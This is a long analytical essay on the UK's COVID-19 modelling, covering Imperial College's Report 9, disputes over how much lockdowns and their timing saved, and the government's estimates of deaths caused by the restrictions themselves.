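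Lewis's other objection is to the model's estimate for lockdown. The model gave lockdown an α of about 1.70, which cuts R by 82%, while every other measure cut it by less than 1%. Yet Sweden's R fell by nearly as much as other countries' without a lockdown. To fit this, the model gave Sweden its own adjustment of 1.27, equivalent to a 72% cut. Lewis calculated that this had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of arising under the model's own assumptions. When he corrected two dates and lengthened the delay from infection to death by three days, which a peer reviewer's comment suggested was reasonable, school closure became slightly more important than lockdown and the Swedish anomaly shrank.

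Lewis also blamed the model's starting assumptions, which heavily favour a single dominant measure, but these turned out to matter less. When he replaced them with neutral ones and kept the original delay, lockdown still dominated. The timing of the measures cannot reliably separate their effects, because most governments introduced them all within a couple of weeks.

He thinks it quite likely that the restrictions had a significant effect. But the precise division of credit fails, and so does the use of 3.1 million as a measure of what lockdowns achieved. The paper described the run without interventions as "illustrative only", a caution that Flaxman left out of his remarks in the press release. The estimate also adds almost no support for the 510,000, because both numbers come from multiplying a fatality ratio of around 1% by the large share of people who catch the virus when nobody reacts.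 The 11 countries have about 370 million people, so 3.2 million deaths without restrictions would be close to 0.9% of them, similar to the 0.8% in Report 9.

#### The 3%

The strongest evidence on the other side is a meta-analysis by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, which pools statistical studies of the first wave. According to Paton, its main finding is that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average.

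The 3% does not contradict the prediction of half a million deaths, because the two figures use different comparisons. The 3% comes from studies that score the strictness of each government's rules, and it compares the average European or American lockdown with a policy of recommendations alone. People stayed at home a great deal under both. The 3% therefore estimates how much legal force added to the effect of advice and fear in the spring of 2020, not how many people would have died if everyone had ignored the virus.

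Epidemiologists also criticised the method. The meta-analysis counts any compulsory measure as a lockdown, from a ban on large events to confinement at home. It leaves out studies built on epidemic models, and a few of the remaining studies account for most of the weight in its average. A more serious problem is that governments bring in strict rules when deaths are about to rise sharply, which makes the rules look useless or harmful in a simple comparison. A country that acts a fortnight earlier may need milder rules and still have fewer deaths. Paton cites a study in Health Economics that found no benefit from acting earlier, but it has the same problem if the researchers measured timing by calendar date rather than by the stage of each epidemic. Ferguson says that timing relative to that stage explains much, though not all, of the difference in first-wave deaths between European countries.

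These are good reasons to distrust the 3%, but not to replace it with 82%. The evidence is consistent with compulsory measures having anything from a modest effect to a large one. Intermittent suppression requires a large effect, because a government must be able to change people's behaviour by announcing a closure. If fear causes most of the fall in contacts, the timing of that fall will depend on when people become frightened rather than on when the number of intensive care patients reaches the threshold for a closure.

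### Would a week have saved 23,000 lives?

According to the Covid Inquiry's executive summary of November 2025, "modelling has established" that England would have had about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in the first wave up to 1 July 2020 if the government had imposed the lockdown on or immediately after 16 March.

Knock and colleagues fitted a model to England's epidemic, then reran it with the restrictions starting a week earlier. First-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400. That range implies about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths than the original 48,600. Moving the lockdown a week later raised deaths to 132,800.

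Simple arithmetic suggests that the central figure is, if anything, low. If infections double every four days, acting a week earlier would prevent about 70% of them. Ferguson was being deliberately conservative when he told MPs in June 2020 that an earlier lockdown might have halved deaths. Arnold and colleagues used a much simpler method, fitting growth rates to confirmed cases before the restrictions, under the mid-March advice and under lockdown. They estimated that with an earlier lockdown there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and that full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. They list two other British estimates, of about 28,000 and 30,000 fewer deaths.

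All these calculations assume that the restrictions made infections start to fall. Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, disputes this. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021), he and Wit rebuilt the model of Knock and colleagues, which let the trend in transmission change only at 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government decisions. They let transmission follow a smooth curve fitted to the data instead, and corrected the assumed times from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to hospital. In the rebuilt model, R probably fell below 1 some days before each of the first two lockdowns.

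They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to say how many would have died under a different timetable. The original model does not account separately for the season or people's own caution, so moving the restrictions also moves everything that coincided with them. They added that their result does not mean lockdowns had no effect. In an earlier paper, *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood concluded that the decline before lockdown apparently would not have reversed without it.

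The date when infections began to fall remains uncertain because nobody observed infections directly and estimates depend on the assumed delays. Arnold and colleagues estimate that confirmed cases began to fall between 3 and 7 April. Subtracting Ferguson's average of nine days from infection to hospital admission puts the peak in infections between 25 and 29 March, just after the lockdown. But testing was expanding at the time, which would make cases appear to peak later than they did. Paton overstates the evidence in calling it well established that infections were falling before all three national lockdowns.

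Even if Wood is right, acting earlier would still have saved many lives. The measures of 16 to 20 March would then have caused most of the fall in infections, and introducing them a week earlier would have meant acting when the epidemic was about a third of the size. Wood's analysis casts doubt on the narrower claim that the legal order caused the fall.

In its letter *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry's words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the confidence that a model allows. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March a week earlier. The estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths therefore assumes that the country began distancing on 9 March and locked down on 16 March. A government that did nothing until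 16 March and then locked down at once would have saved fewer people, because infections would have grown unchecked for that first week. Distancing on 9 March would also have meant acting before the government's own advisers called for it. They asked for household isolation only on 13 March, and their data were missing most hospital cases.

In his statement, Ferguson gives 48% as the reduction in deaths up to the end of November 2020, while the Inquiry gave it as the reduction by 1 July. The difference matters little, because the paper's numbers for 1 July give 47%. He says the saving was not larger because the autumn wave grows slightly faster in the model when fewer people are immune, but that can't explain why the saving by July was also only about half.

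Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, Oxford academics who write the blog Trust the Evidence, went further than the regulator. On the day the Inquiry's report came out, they complained in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2025) that the Inquiry often took premises at face value. Johnston (2026) summarised their fuller attack for GB News in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They argued that the model rests on untestable assumptions and mixes earlier legal orders with earlier voluntary caution. They also said the Inquiry had contradicted itself by criticising ministers for failing to tell scenarios from forecasts and then presenting a scenario as a fact.

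The last point is fair, and the regulator came to the same conclusion about mixing. They were wrong to add that the work was not a peer-reviewed study, since Knock and colleagues published it in Science Translational Medicine in July 2021. They would have done better to cite Wood and Wit, who had tried and failed to reproduce its conclusions.

The Inquiry conceded only the wording. In his reply, Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive, and blamed the effort to condense 800 pages into a short summary. He noted that the main text says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, and promised stricter checks on statistics in later summaries. On what the model had moved, he answered that the paper had not made it clear and that the point "does not change the position". He wrote that Hallett's finding rested on all the evidence before her, including a consensus among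 witnesses that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. That is a reasonable defence of the finding on timing but a poor one of the number, which came from one model. The Inquiry's shorter summary still introduces the number with the words "modelling shows".

Preventing deaths in the first wave would also not necessarily have reduced deaths over the whole pandemic. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not suggest that the final toll, 227,000 by 2023, would have been lower. Knock and colleagues had warned that an earlier lockdown could lead to a larger second wave unless the government also brought the autumn restrictions forward. People who avoided infection in the spring would still have been susceptible when Alpha arrived in the winter, and whether they survived until they were vaccinated would have depended on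 how quickly ministers locked down again.

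## Why did the model leave out deaths caused by the restrictions?

In CovidSim, a simulated person can die only after catching the virus, and restrictions affect only how many people meet. The program therefore would not count the death of an uninfected cancer patient who missed treatment because of the restrictions. Every death toll in Report 9's tables, from 5,600 to 550,000, counts only deaths from COVID-19.

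Ferguson and colleagues limited the scope of their report in its introduction: "We do not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy here." They said they would look at feasibility, chiefly at what each strategy would do to hospitals. They added that suppression carries "enormous social and economic costs", which might themselves damage people's health in the short and longer term. So they knew that the policy might harm people who never caught the virus. But when a stroke patient stays away from hospital, the harm is medical, and the exclusion covers it only if all harm to health from restrictions counts as a by-product of economic loss.

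The team also left out deaths that would have counted against mitigation:

| Deaths left out | Policy under which most would occur | Effect of leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 patients who cannot get a hospital bed | Mitigation, or no measures | Mitigation looks less deadly than it is |
| Other patients whom overwhelmed hospitals cannot treat | Mitigation, or no measures | Mitigation looks less deadly than it is |
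| People harmed by the restrictions, for instance through missed care, isolation or lost income | Suppression, because it lasts much longer | Suppression looks less deadly than it is |

Ferguson told the Inquiry that if hospitals had been overwhelmed, the infection fatality rate could have come close to the share of infected people who need a hospital bed, which Report 9 put at 4.4%. At that rate, the 52.7 million infections of an uncontrolled epidemic would have caused 2.3 million deaths. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone who needed a hospital bed would die.

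On the report's severity figures, the 258,000 deaths under the best mitigation package imply about 380,000 patients who need critical care, half of whom the model assumes will survive. If all 5,000 surge beds stayed full for 100 days and each patient spent ten days in one, hospitals could treat 50,000. If all the others died, the toll would rise by about 160,000, to around 420,000. Some of them would survive on ordinary wards, so the real increase would be smaller. Intermittent suppression with all four restrictions mostly keeps demand within 5,000 beds, so its death toll needs little correction. Leaving out the deaths caused by bed shortages therefore made mitigation look better relative to suppression, which counts against the accusation that the Imperial team tilted its figures towards lockdown.

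The team warned readers more clearly about leaving out deaths from overwhelmed health systems than about leaving out deaths caused by the restrictions. Beside the figure of 510,000 deaths, it wrote that the number took no account of overwhelmed health systems, and it introduced the 250,000 deaths predicted under mitigation with the words "even if all patients were able to be treated". The team gave no such warning with the suppression figures, apart from a remark that closing schools might keep hospital staff at home. The tables do not mention that suppression, the policy with the fewest predicted deaths, might also cause some.

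### The reasons, and the evidence for them

Ferguson and colleagues did not explain why they left out deaths caused by the restrictions. Ferguson also did not mention these deaths among the eight key limitations of Report 9 that he listed for the Inquiry in 2023. Any explanation has to rely on what he and others have said about how the advisers worked.

The best-documented explanation, that officials asked about hospitals, accounts for the hospital results the team had to hand but not for the scope of Report 9. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government put narrow questions to SAGE about the likely effect of single measures and did not ask it to lay out the strategic options until April 2020, although governments had asked earlier SAGEs on which he sat for options. Riley made a similar complaint about February 2020, when officials wanted views on school closures and the reasonable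 worst case but did not ask whether restrictions could contain the virus. The slides that the government's science office requested on 14 March also dealt with hospital demand. But the team wrote Report 9 because the public wanted to see the modelling, and nothing in Ferguson's account suggests that an official limited what the paper could cover.

The government also separated scientific from economic advice. According to Ferguson, officials repeatedly reminded SAGE's members to give scientific advice, not operational or policy advice. Vallance and Whitty took that advice to ministers, who were supposed to get economic advice from the Treasury and other departments. Ferguson described a complete separation between SAGE and COBR, the committee in which ministers manage emergencies. He could see very little of what the government was planning or which outcomes it would refuse to accept.

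It is much harder to find out who, if anyone, combined the two kinds of advice. Riley told the Inquiry that he agreed with John Edmunds, who had called it a "massive failure" that the government did not share its economic evidence or explain how it used that evidence. Their complaint is about publication, so the Treasury may have had an analysis that it did not release. But when Riley gave evidence, he had been on secondment to the government's health security agency for two years and still knew of no definitive account of what the alternatives in March 2020 would have been. The closest thing to a comparison seems to be a summary of the benefits and drawbacks of suppression and mitigation, which modellers on SPI-M-O wrote on 11 March without being asked. The Inquiry has kept a similar division, with political decisions in Module 2 and the economic response in Module 9.

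SAGE sometimes went beyond its role and weighed a measure's benefits against its social and economic burden. In April 2020 it recommended masks for indoor public spaces even though it expected little effect, because, as Ferguson explains, masks placed little social or economic burden on people. SAGE could evidently make such a judgement when the burden was small and fairly obvious, but it had no economists to help it do the same for two years of closures. Ferguson told the Inquiry that including economists and more social scientists would have been "to the good".

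Time was clearly short. Ferguson says he worked more than 18 hours a day, seven days a week, from January to March 2020, and he was still emailing Whitty and Vallance about hospital figures at 3.37 a.m. on 15 March. He also told the Inquiry that his group lacked the capability to weigh costs against benefits thoroughly, which would have needed a dedicated group, and that none of the advisers had properly evaluated the cost of inaction either. He did have some access to health economists, however. He directed a research unit, run jointly with Public Health England, that had taken the title "Modelling and Health Economics" when it won new funding in 2019. Imperial's response team also had a health economics group, though it worked mostly on other countries. But these economists had no model that linked their work to an epidemic.

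Another possible reason is that no one had a tested way of predicting deaths from closures on this scale, because no country had tried them for so long. This reason is inferred, since Ferguson mentions the lack of validated models only when discussing voluntary changes in behaviour. It also does not fully excuse the omission. The team largely guessed how far distancing would cut contacts, because the simulation could not run without those figures. The team could have given a range of guesses for indirect deaths too, and stated how many such deaths would reverse the ranking of the policies, which requires only subtraction.

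Ferguson's views on the role of advisers may also have played a part. He holds that scientists have no more democratic right to determine policy than any other citizen, and that officials will find it hard to trust people who advise them in private while campaigning for one option. His disagreement with Riley in March 2020 shows that he held this view at the time. But it is a poor reason to leave out deaths caused by the restrictions. Estimating how many people a closure might kill is no more a policy decision than estimating how many it might save, and an adviser who wants ministers to choose for themselves has good reason to give them both estimates.

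### The email of 10 March

In his email to Ben Warner in Downing Street, six days before Report 9 came out, Ferguson classed the coming epidemic as a natural disaster. He added that the cure, meaning shutdowns and massive social distancing, "could be worse than the disease". He did not know whether Britain could sustain restrictions like China's or Italy's for the months before a vaccine arrived. He wrote that if the prime minister and the cabinet understood the likely toll of mitigation and still wanted to pursue it, there was "a rational basis to that decision which I would say the science supports".

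The line about the cure raises a possibility rather than giving an estimate, and it comes in an email meant to alarm. Ferguson told the Inquiry that he was warning Downing Street what its policy would lead to, and that he did not see the email as advocating a different one. But the line does rule out the explanation that Report 9 left out these deaths because nobody on the team had thought of the problem. In his statement, Ferguson also gives the "huge economic and social costs" of long-term restrictions, which were not part of the calculation, as one reason why he did not press for suppression before 13 March.

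On 10 March Ferguson regarded mitigation as a defensible choice, but on 16 March he signed a paper that called suppression the only viable strategy. The estimates of the virus had changed very little, and the expected intensive care burden per infection was much the same as on 1 March. The change was in what the NHS and the government were prepared to say. NHS England stated on 13 March that hospitals could not cope. Ferguson told the Inquiry that, until about 14 March, it had not been clear to SAGE's independent members that exceeding NHS capacity was "an absolute red line".

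### From full hospitals to "the only viable strategy"

That red line is a premise in Report 9's main argument, although the authors never state it outright. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Even the best mitigation package would need many times more intensive care beds than Britain could provide.
2. A government must not let demand exceed capacity, whatever it costs to prevent that.
3. Suppression can keep demand within capacity.
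4. Suppression is therefore the only viable strategy.

CovidSim supports the first step, and it supports the third if schools close and the government acts early. The second step is a value judgement, which no epidemic simulation could support.

In March 2020 it was not obvious that exceeding hospital capacity was unacceptable. Ferguson told the Inquiry that British plans for a lethal pandemic had always allowed for more patients than hospitals could treat, and relied on emergency expansion and triage, in which doctors decide who gets treatment. When the modellers and clinicians met on 1 March, they all recognised that demand would far exceed normal capacity, as earlier plans had assumed. The government then decided that it could not accept this. That political decision was very understandable, but it left open how much the country should be willing to give up to keep hospitals from being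 overwhelmed.

The same argument would favour suppression even against a much milder virus. With an IFR of 0.1%, the best mitigation package would lead to about 29,000 deaths and a peak demand of 6,700 intensive care beds, still more than the 5,000 available. By the same four steps, suppression would again be the only viable strategy, with schools closed for most of two years. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, so people who find the argument convincing at an IFR of 0.9% are relying on the death toll being a quarter of a million instead of 29,000. They are weighing the benefits of suppression against its costs, which Report 9 does not estimate.

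Suppression also has to be viable, and the Imperial team doubted that it would last. On the page before their conclusion, they wrote that many countries might find it infeasible in the long term, and that mitigation might then halve deaths. In their summary, they use milder language and call suppression "the preferred policy option" for countries able to achieve it. This wording at least allows for a choice between two policies, but ranking them requires the costs of both.

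Defenders of the report can answer that in March 2020, with a quarter of a million deaths in prospect and hospitals about to be overwhelmed, the virus was so much more dangerous than the restrictions that a government could act without estimating the harm from missed appointments. This is persuasive for the first few weeks, and the report did include the qualifier "at the current time". A short suppression also leaves a government free to change its mind. The answer is much weaker for intermittent suppression over two years, because the harm adds up with each closure, so a team proposing that policy had more reason to ask about those harms than one proposing a single lockdown.

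### The argument over the omission

In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* (2020), the philosophers Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argue that leaders who impose severe restrictions have a duty to make sure they have good enough evidence for doing so. They think leaders failed in this duty in the spring of 2020, because the projections were inadequate and there was too little evidence that lockdowns worked. On this view, the government is mainly responsible for the omission of deaths caused by the restrictions, because modellers may publish an estimate without those deaths, but a cabinet should ask for them before acting on it.

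Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White (2021) replied in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* that the critics had not supported their factual claims, including the claim that lockdowns did more harm than good. They concluded only that whether lockdowns were justified was still an open question. Their reply works against anyone who assumes that counting indirect deaths would obviously have overturned Report 9. It is less effective on the question of duty, because if nobody in March 2020 could show whether closures would do more harm than good, leaders were acting without that evidence, which was the original complaint.

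People still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when evidence is missing and delay is itself harmful. Spending a week on a proper study of the restrictions' harms would have let the epidemic more than triple. That is a strong reason to act first, but it doesn't justify putting off the study afterwards. But Ferguson agreed at the Inquiry that advisers lacked a clear understanding of the government's objectives throughout 2020.

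Mark Woolhouse, one of the most persistent critics from inside the advisory system, argued in his book *The Year the World Went Mad* (2022) that the harm done by lockdowns got far too little weight. Counsel to the Inquiry put two of his criticisms to Ferguson, that the government had relied too heavily on modelling and that nobody needs a model to see that a dangerous virus calls for practical measures. Ferguson agreed with the second, but replied to the first that a model gives some idea of the absolute size of an intervention's effect, which people would otherwise have to guess. That is a good reason to model deaths from the virus, and it applies equally to deaths from the restrictions, which the government was left to guess.

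Pawson traces the problem to the way these models represent policies. CovidSim reduces school closure to a few fixed changes in contacts. In England, closing schools involved official guidance with hundreds of recommendations, and most schools stayed open for vulnerable children and the children of critical workers, whom the government defined in eight broad categories. If a policy appears in a model only as a change in contacts, the model cannot show the policy's side effects. Pawson's examples include more mental illness, more domestic abuse and fewer cancer referrals, but also less pollution and less pressure on emergency departments.

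Pawson sides with evaluators who think that nobody can fully understand a system this complicated, but that partial knowledge of its components is possible and very useful. He wants policymakers to draw on a wider range of evidence rather than rely on a bigger model. His argument therefore only partly supports critics of the omission. It is a good reason not to let one simulation settle a national strategy, but also a reason to distrust any single figure for indirect deaths that the Imperial team might have added.

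The most common defence is that modellers may answer one question at a time. The deaths under a policy are the deaths from the virus plus all the others, and two teams can estimate them separately. Ferguson told the Inquiry that "none of the models" covered the indirect consequences of interventions, and agreed that this was because their purpose was to work out how the virus would spread and what it would do to people's health. But this division works only if somebody estimates the other deaths, and if the team that estimated the virus deaths doesn't judge the whole policy on those alone. Nobody is known to have estimated the other deaths in March 2020, yet the Imperial team called suppression "the only viable strategy", a judgement that depends on both estimates.

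In *Science and policy in extremis* (2021), the philosopher Jonathan Birch considers whether advisers should give such verdicts at all. He distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which recommends no particular policy, from "normatively heavy" advice, which does. He thinks advisers should normally keep their advice light, so that the public can hold politicians accountable for decisions, but may recommend a course of action in a grave emergency. He thinks SAGE's major mistake in early 2020 was that it relied too heavily on its reasonable worst-case assumptions, not that it endorsed a strategy.

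By Birch's standard, the recommendation in Report 9 was heavy advice in the kind of emergency that permits it. This defends the report better than Ferguson can on his own principles, since he believes that advisers should leave policy alone. Birch does not argue this, but permission to recommend a policy ought to come with a stricter duty of disclosure. Advisers who report only the number of beds needed can leave a policy's other effects to someone else, but those who recommend a policy are judging it as a whole and should say at that point what they have not counted. Report 9 did this only in part. The sentence after its recommendation said that the social and economic effects "will be profound", but not that they might include deaths.

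Riley told the Inquiry that scientific advice would have been easier to scope if ministers had set an objective, such as getting an effective vaccine to as many people at risk as possible before they caught the virus, while minimising the indirect harms of the restrictions. Hallett replied that a minister would list everything, from deaths and infections to the economy and education, and would be criticised for leaving anything out. Riley conceded that a long list would not help. He wanted two or three aims and a rough idea of how to trade them off, agreed in advance for reasonably foreseeable kinds of emergency. If ministers choose no framework, he said, everyone else creates an implicit one, and the response may over-emphasise deaths or miss some things completely.

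### Daedalus, a model with an economy in it

Imperial's health economics group, led by Katharina Hauck, later built Daedalus, the kind of model the team had lacked in March 2020. Of the COVID-19 transmission models that Ferguson describes in his statement, only Daedalus includes economic effects. Like the London School's model, it is compartmental, but it divides the population into 63 sectors of the economy, each with its own pattern of contacts. In the model, closing a sector prevents some infections but loses the value of what that sector would have produced.

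The program then searches for the least costly pattern of closures. In simplified form, it chooses how far to open each sector at each time so as to make total output

Σ vᵢ xᵢ(t)

as large as possible, while keeping H(t) ≤ H_max throughout. Here vᵢ is the normal output of sector i, xᵢ(t) is the share of that sector's activity that is open at time t, H(t) is the number of hospital or intensive care patients, and H_max is the most that hospitals can take. A sector that adds a lot to output and little to transmission stays open, and one that does the reverse closes first.

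David Haw and colleagues (2022) applied this to the United Kingdom in *Optimizing social and economic activity while containing SARS-CoV-2 transmission using DAEDALUS*. They estimated that, over six months, selective closures would produce between £161 billion and £193 billion more output than a blanket lockdown of non-essential activities, a gain of 24% to 29%, while keeping much of the education sector open. Report 9 could not have found such a policy, because general distancing in CovidSim cuts contacts by the same 25% in every workplace, regardless of sector. The estimate depends on the government opening and closing sectors as precisely as the program specifies, which few governments managed.

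Daedalus measures the cost of restrictions in lost output. Like the model in Report 9, it does not estimate how many people the restrictions would kill. It does not convert lost output into deaths or count the operations and diagnoses that patients miss. It also treats hospital capacity as a limit that every solution must meet. It can therefore find the cheapest way to respect the government's red line of March 2020, but it takes that line as given. Running the program with several different limits would show how much output, in pounds, the country gives up for each bed it keeps free, which is part of the comparison missing from Report 9.

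## Would counting those deaths have changed the conclusion?

On the numbers available in 2020, counting the deaths that restrictions caused would probably not have put mitigation ahead of suppression. In Report 9's figures, mitigation leads to 237,000 more COVID-19 deaths than suppression, and the government's estimates of indirect deaths are well below that. The gap is much smaller when Britain's actual death toll replaces the predicted one, and it disappears under some assumptions about recessions.

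A death counts against a policy only if the person would have lived under the alternative. For example, a woman with chest pain might have died at home in April 2020 because she feared catching the virus in hospital, wanted to "protect the NHS" as the government asked, or was waiting for an ambulance that was busy with COVID-19 patients. The slogan was government policy, but the fear and the busy ambulances came with the epidemic and would probably have been worse if the country had let the virus spread.

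### What happened to people without the virus

Heart attacks show how hard it is to separate these causes. English hospitals admitted 2,061 heart attack patients a week in 2019 but only 1,335 a week by the end of March 2020, according to *Ischaemic heart disease*, an expert report for the Covid Inquiry (Gale and Nadarajah, 2024). Over the same period, more people than usual died of heart disease outside hospital. Admissions fell by 23% for the type of attack that usually means a completely blocked artery, and by 42% for the other type, whose symptoms are easier to ignore.

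But admissions began to fall before the lockdown. Gale and Nadarajah write that nobody knows why, but they think people were probably afraid of hospitals, wanted to leave room for COVID-19 patients, or died of COVID-19 at home. Hospitals continued to provide emergency treatment to reopen blocked arteries throughout. The second English lockdown, in November 2020, had a smaller effect on admissions than the first. The two lockdowns should have had more similar effects if the legal order had been the main reason heart patients stayed at home.

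People also stayed away from their family doctors. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Direct and Indirect Health Impacts of COVID-19 in England*, published in September 2021, reported a drop of 23 million consultations in 2020. Among patients who had avoided making an appointment, 35% gave worry about burdening the NHS as a key reason and 30% gave the risk of catching the virus. On this evidence, the government's message kept about as many people away as fear of infection did, though some would have worried about the NHS without it.

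Among cancers, bowel cancer is the best-documented case. Bhangu and Nepogodiev (2024), in *Unveiling the hidden impact*, another report for the Inquiry, cite official figures showing 1,630 more deaths from colorectal and anal cancer than expected by the end of 2022. They advise caution because the figures do not allow for an ageing population and may include people who also had COVID-19, or whose cancer was diagnosed before the pandemic or after the first lockdown. By 2021 hospitals seemed to have caught up on the diagnoses they had missed in 2020.

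Bhangu and Nepogodiev attribute late diagnosis to both policy and the virus itself. Distancing rules made each examination take longer, and doctors may have missed signs of cancer over the telephone. But staff were also off sick or treating COVID-19 patients, and hospitals cancelled operations for lack of intensive care beds. Late diagnosis matters a great deal to individual patients, since 93% survive five years if doctors find the cancer at stage 1 and only 10% at stage 4. They expect the effect on national survival figures to be small and to take years to appear.

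In March 2026 Hallett published the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, on health care. She found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had paused cancer screening, which led to missed diagnoses and eventually to deaths, and that hospitals across the UK had cancelled millions of non-urgent operations. She did not estimate the total number of deaths. She attributed these decisions to the health service's near collapse, writing that "we coped, but only just". Mitigation would have required clearing many more beds, so deaths from postponed care are at least as much an argument against mitigation as against suppression.

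Alcohol is a clearer case of harm from the restrictions. Alcohol deaths in England rose by 20%, or about 1,200, in 2020, while unplanned hospital admissions linked to alcohol fell by 3%. Some people probably drank more because they were isolated, and some did not get help in time. Registered suicides in England and Wales fell in 2020, partly because inquests were delayed, though many people had expected a rise.

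By contrast, fatal road accidents fell by 16% in 2020 compared with the previous five years, which means around 300 fewer deaths. Flu-like illness also fell, peaking at 3.8 cases per 100,000 people in the winter of 2020–21, compared with between 20 and 59 in the three winters before. *J-value assessment of how best to combat Covid-19* (Thomas, 2020) cites figures of about 17,000 flu deaths a year in England before the pandemic, so there may have been more than 10,000 fewer flu deaths that winter. The health department attributes the drop in flu to distancing, less foreign travel and higher uptake of the flu vaccine.

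Death registrations from that winter fit this. Jason Oke, an Oxford statistician quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to document published by SAGE*, noted 41,000 COVID-19 deaths between mid-October 2020 and mid-January 2021 but only 30,000 excess deaths, because fewer people than usual were dying of other causes. Part of that difference is people who died of COVID-19 but would otherwise have died of something else that winter. Some of the people who avoided dying of flu that winter will have died of it in later winters.

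### What the government estimated

The fullest British estimate is *Direct and Indirect Impacts of COVID-19 on Excess Deaths and Morbidity*, which the Department of Health and Social Care wrote in July 2020 with the Office for National Statistics, the Government Actuary's Department and the Home Office. It covers England and excludes deaths that would have happened within a year anyway. It assumes a two-month lockdown, 900 COVID-19 deaths a week until March 2021, and a year of reduced emergency care.

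To compare deaths at different ages, the departments used the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year in perfect health. A year with an illness counts for less. If someone with 0.7 of perfect health would have lived another ten years, their death counts as seven QALYs lost. The last column here is the July paper's QALYs divided by its deaths.

| Cause | Projected deaths in England | QALYs per death |
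|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 itself, to March 2021 | 67,000 | 7.9 |
| Less emergency care | 16,000 | 2.6 |
| Changes in adult social care | 26,000 | 2.8 |
| Postponed non-urgent operations | 12,500 | 3.6 |
| Late cancer diagnosis | 1,400 | 2.5 |
| Lockdown (cleaner air, fewer accidents) | 3,000 fewer | 10 |
| Recession, first year | 4,500 fewer | 6.7 |
| Recession, years two to five | 18,000 | 8.7 |
| Recession, long-run effect on the young | 15,000 | 19.6 |

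The indirect deaths add up to about 81,000, more than the 67,000 from the virus. In QALYs the two are nearly equal, at 554,000 and 530,000. Both totals are for a country with restrictions in place, so they do not show that the restrictions did as much harm as good. Without restrictions, the departments thought that 400,000 people might die of COVID-19 even if every patient got a bed, and up to a million more if hospitals could not treat them.

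Some of the entries look doubtful in hindsight. The social care row includes 10,000 care home residents who died without a COVID-19 diagnosis in March and April 2020. Few residents could get a test then, so the virus probably killed some of them. The lockdown row is based on the assumption that alcohol misuse would fall.

The short-run estimates can be roughly checked against the first two years' totals of 185,000 certified COVID-19 deaths and fewer than 170,000 excess deaths. The July paper assumed that 25,000 of the first 32,000 people to die of COVID-19 would otherwise have lived at least another year. If the same share applies throughout, the virus accounts for about 145,000 of the excess deaths. That leaves at most 25,000 for everything else, after subtracting the lives saved by cleaner air, emptier roads and the absence of a flu season. The remainder would be larger if more of those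 who died of COVID-19 would have died within a year anyway, which is possible. But on this evidence, the net indirect toll in those two years was tens of thousands at most, excluding later deaths from cancers found late or from lost income.

In December 2020 the departments updated their work. The new version of the Department of Health and Social Care's *Direct and Indirect Impacts of COVID-19 on Excess Deaths and Morbidity* (2020) put the deaths from the recession at 40,000 over up to 50 years. It also compared the coming winter with one in which the government did little or nothing and people became cautious only when hospitals were already overwhelmed. Over three months, England would then have had:

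- 97,000 more deaths from COVID-19 itself;
- 76,000 more because patients could not get hospital care;
- 43,000 more among people who depend on social care;
- 12,000 more because of disrupted emergency care.

The last two groups are indirect deaths that restrictions prevent.

The departments could not make the same comparison for the recession or for the effects of living under restrictions, because they had no accepted way of estimating how much people would have distanced voluntarily or how that would have affected the economy. They therefore warned that their main estimates "cannot be used to evaluate the impact of measures" against the virus, though people often use these papers for that purpose.

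### Do recessions kill?

In rich countries, death rates have tended to fall during recessions. On this basis, the July paper projects 4,500 fewer deaths in the first year, mostly from heart disease, dementia and respiratory illness. It cites developing countries such as Brazil and Mexico as exceptions.

The counterargument is that the harm comes later. The same paper projects 18,000 extra deaths in years two to five, mainly from heart disease, and 15,000 over the lifetimes of people aged 15 to 24 in 2020 who entered a poor job market. It assumes that each 1% of lost GDP raises this younger group's death rates by 0.3%. Another method, based on how deprivation varies across England, gives 17,000 extra deaths for every year that GDP stays low, though the departments considered that scenario worse than most economists expected. They rated all these long-run estimates as not very robust, because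 a lockdown recession differs from earlier ones.

Forecasters in spring 2020 expected unemployment to reach around 10%, but it peaked at about 5% because the government paid most of the wages of workers who had been sent home. The estimate of 18,000 rests on a forecast rise in unemployment, so it was probably too high. However, the government borrowed money for the wage scheme, and if later governments cut health spending to pay for it, people's health will still suffer.

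Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol University, estimated the link between income and life directly. His method, the J-value, compares what a safety measure costs with the most that a society should be willing to pay for the extra life it brings. For very expensive measures he added a further test, that the lost income must not shorten lives by more than the measure lengthens them. He linked the two by

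X / X₀ = (G / G₀)^0.09,

where G₀ and G are GDP per head before and after, and X₀ and X are the average number of years people have left to live, about 42 in Britain. If GDP per head fell by 10% and stayed there, the formula gives a 0.9% fall in remaining life, or nearly five months each.

Thomas applied this to a year-long lockdown that ends with mass vaccination. He compared it with an epidemic in which nobody does anything and hospitals collapse. In his own simple model, that epidemic kills 990,000 people. The lockdown saves 16.5 million years of life, or a quarter of a year for each person in Britain. He calculated that a lasting 6.4% fall in GDP per head would cancel out that gain.

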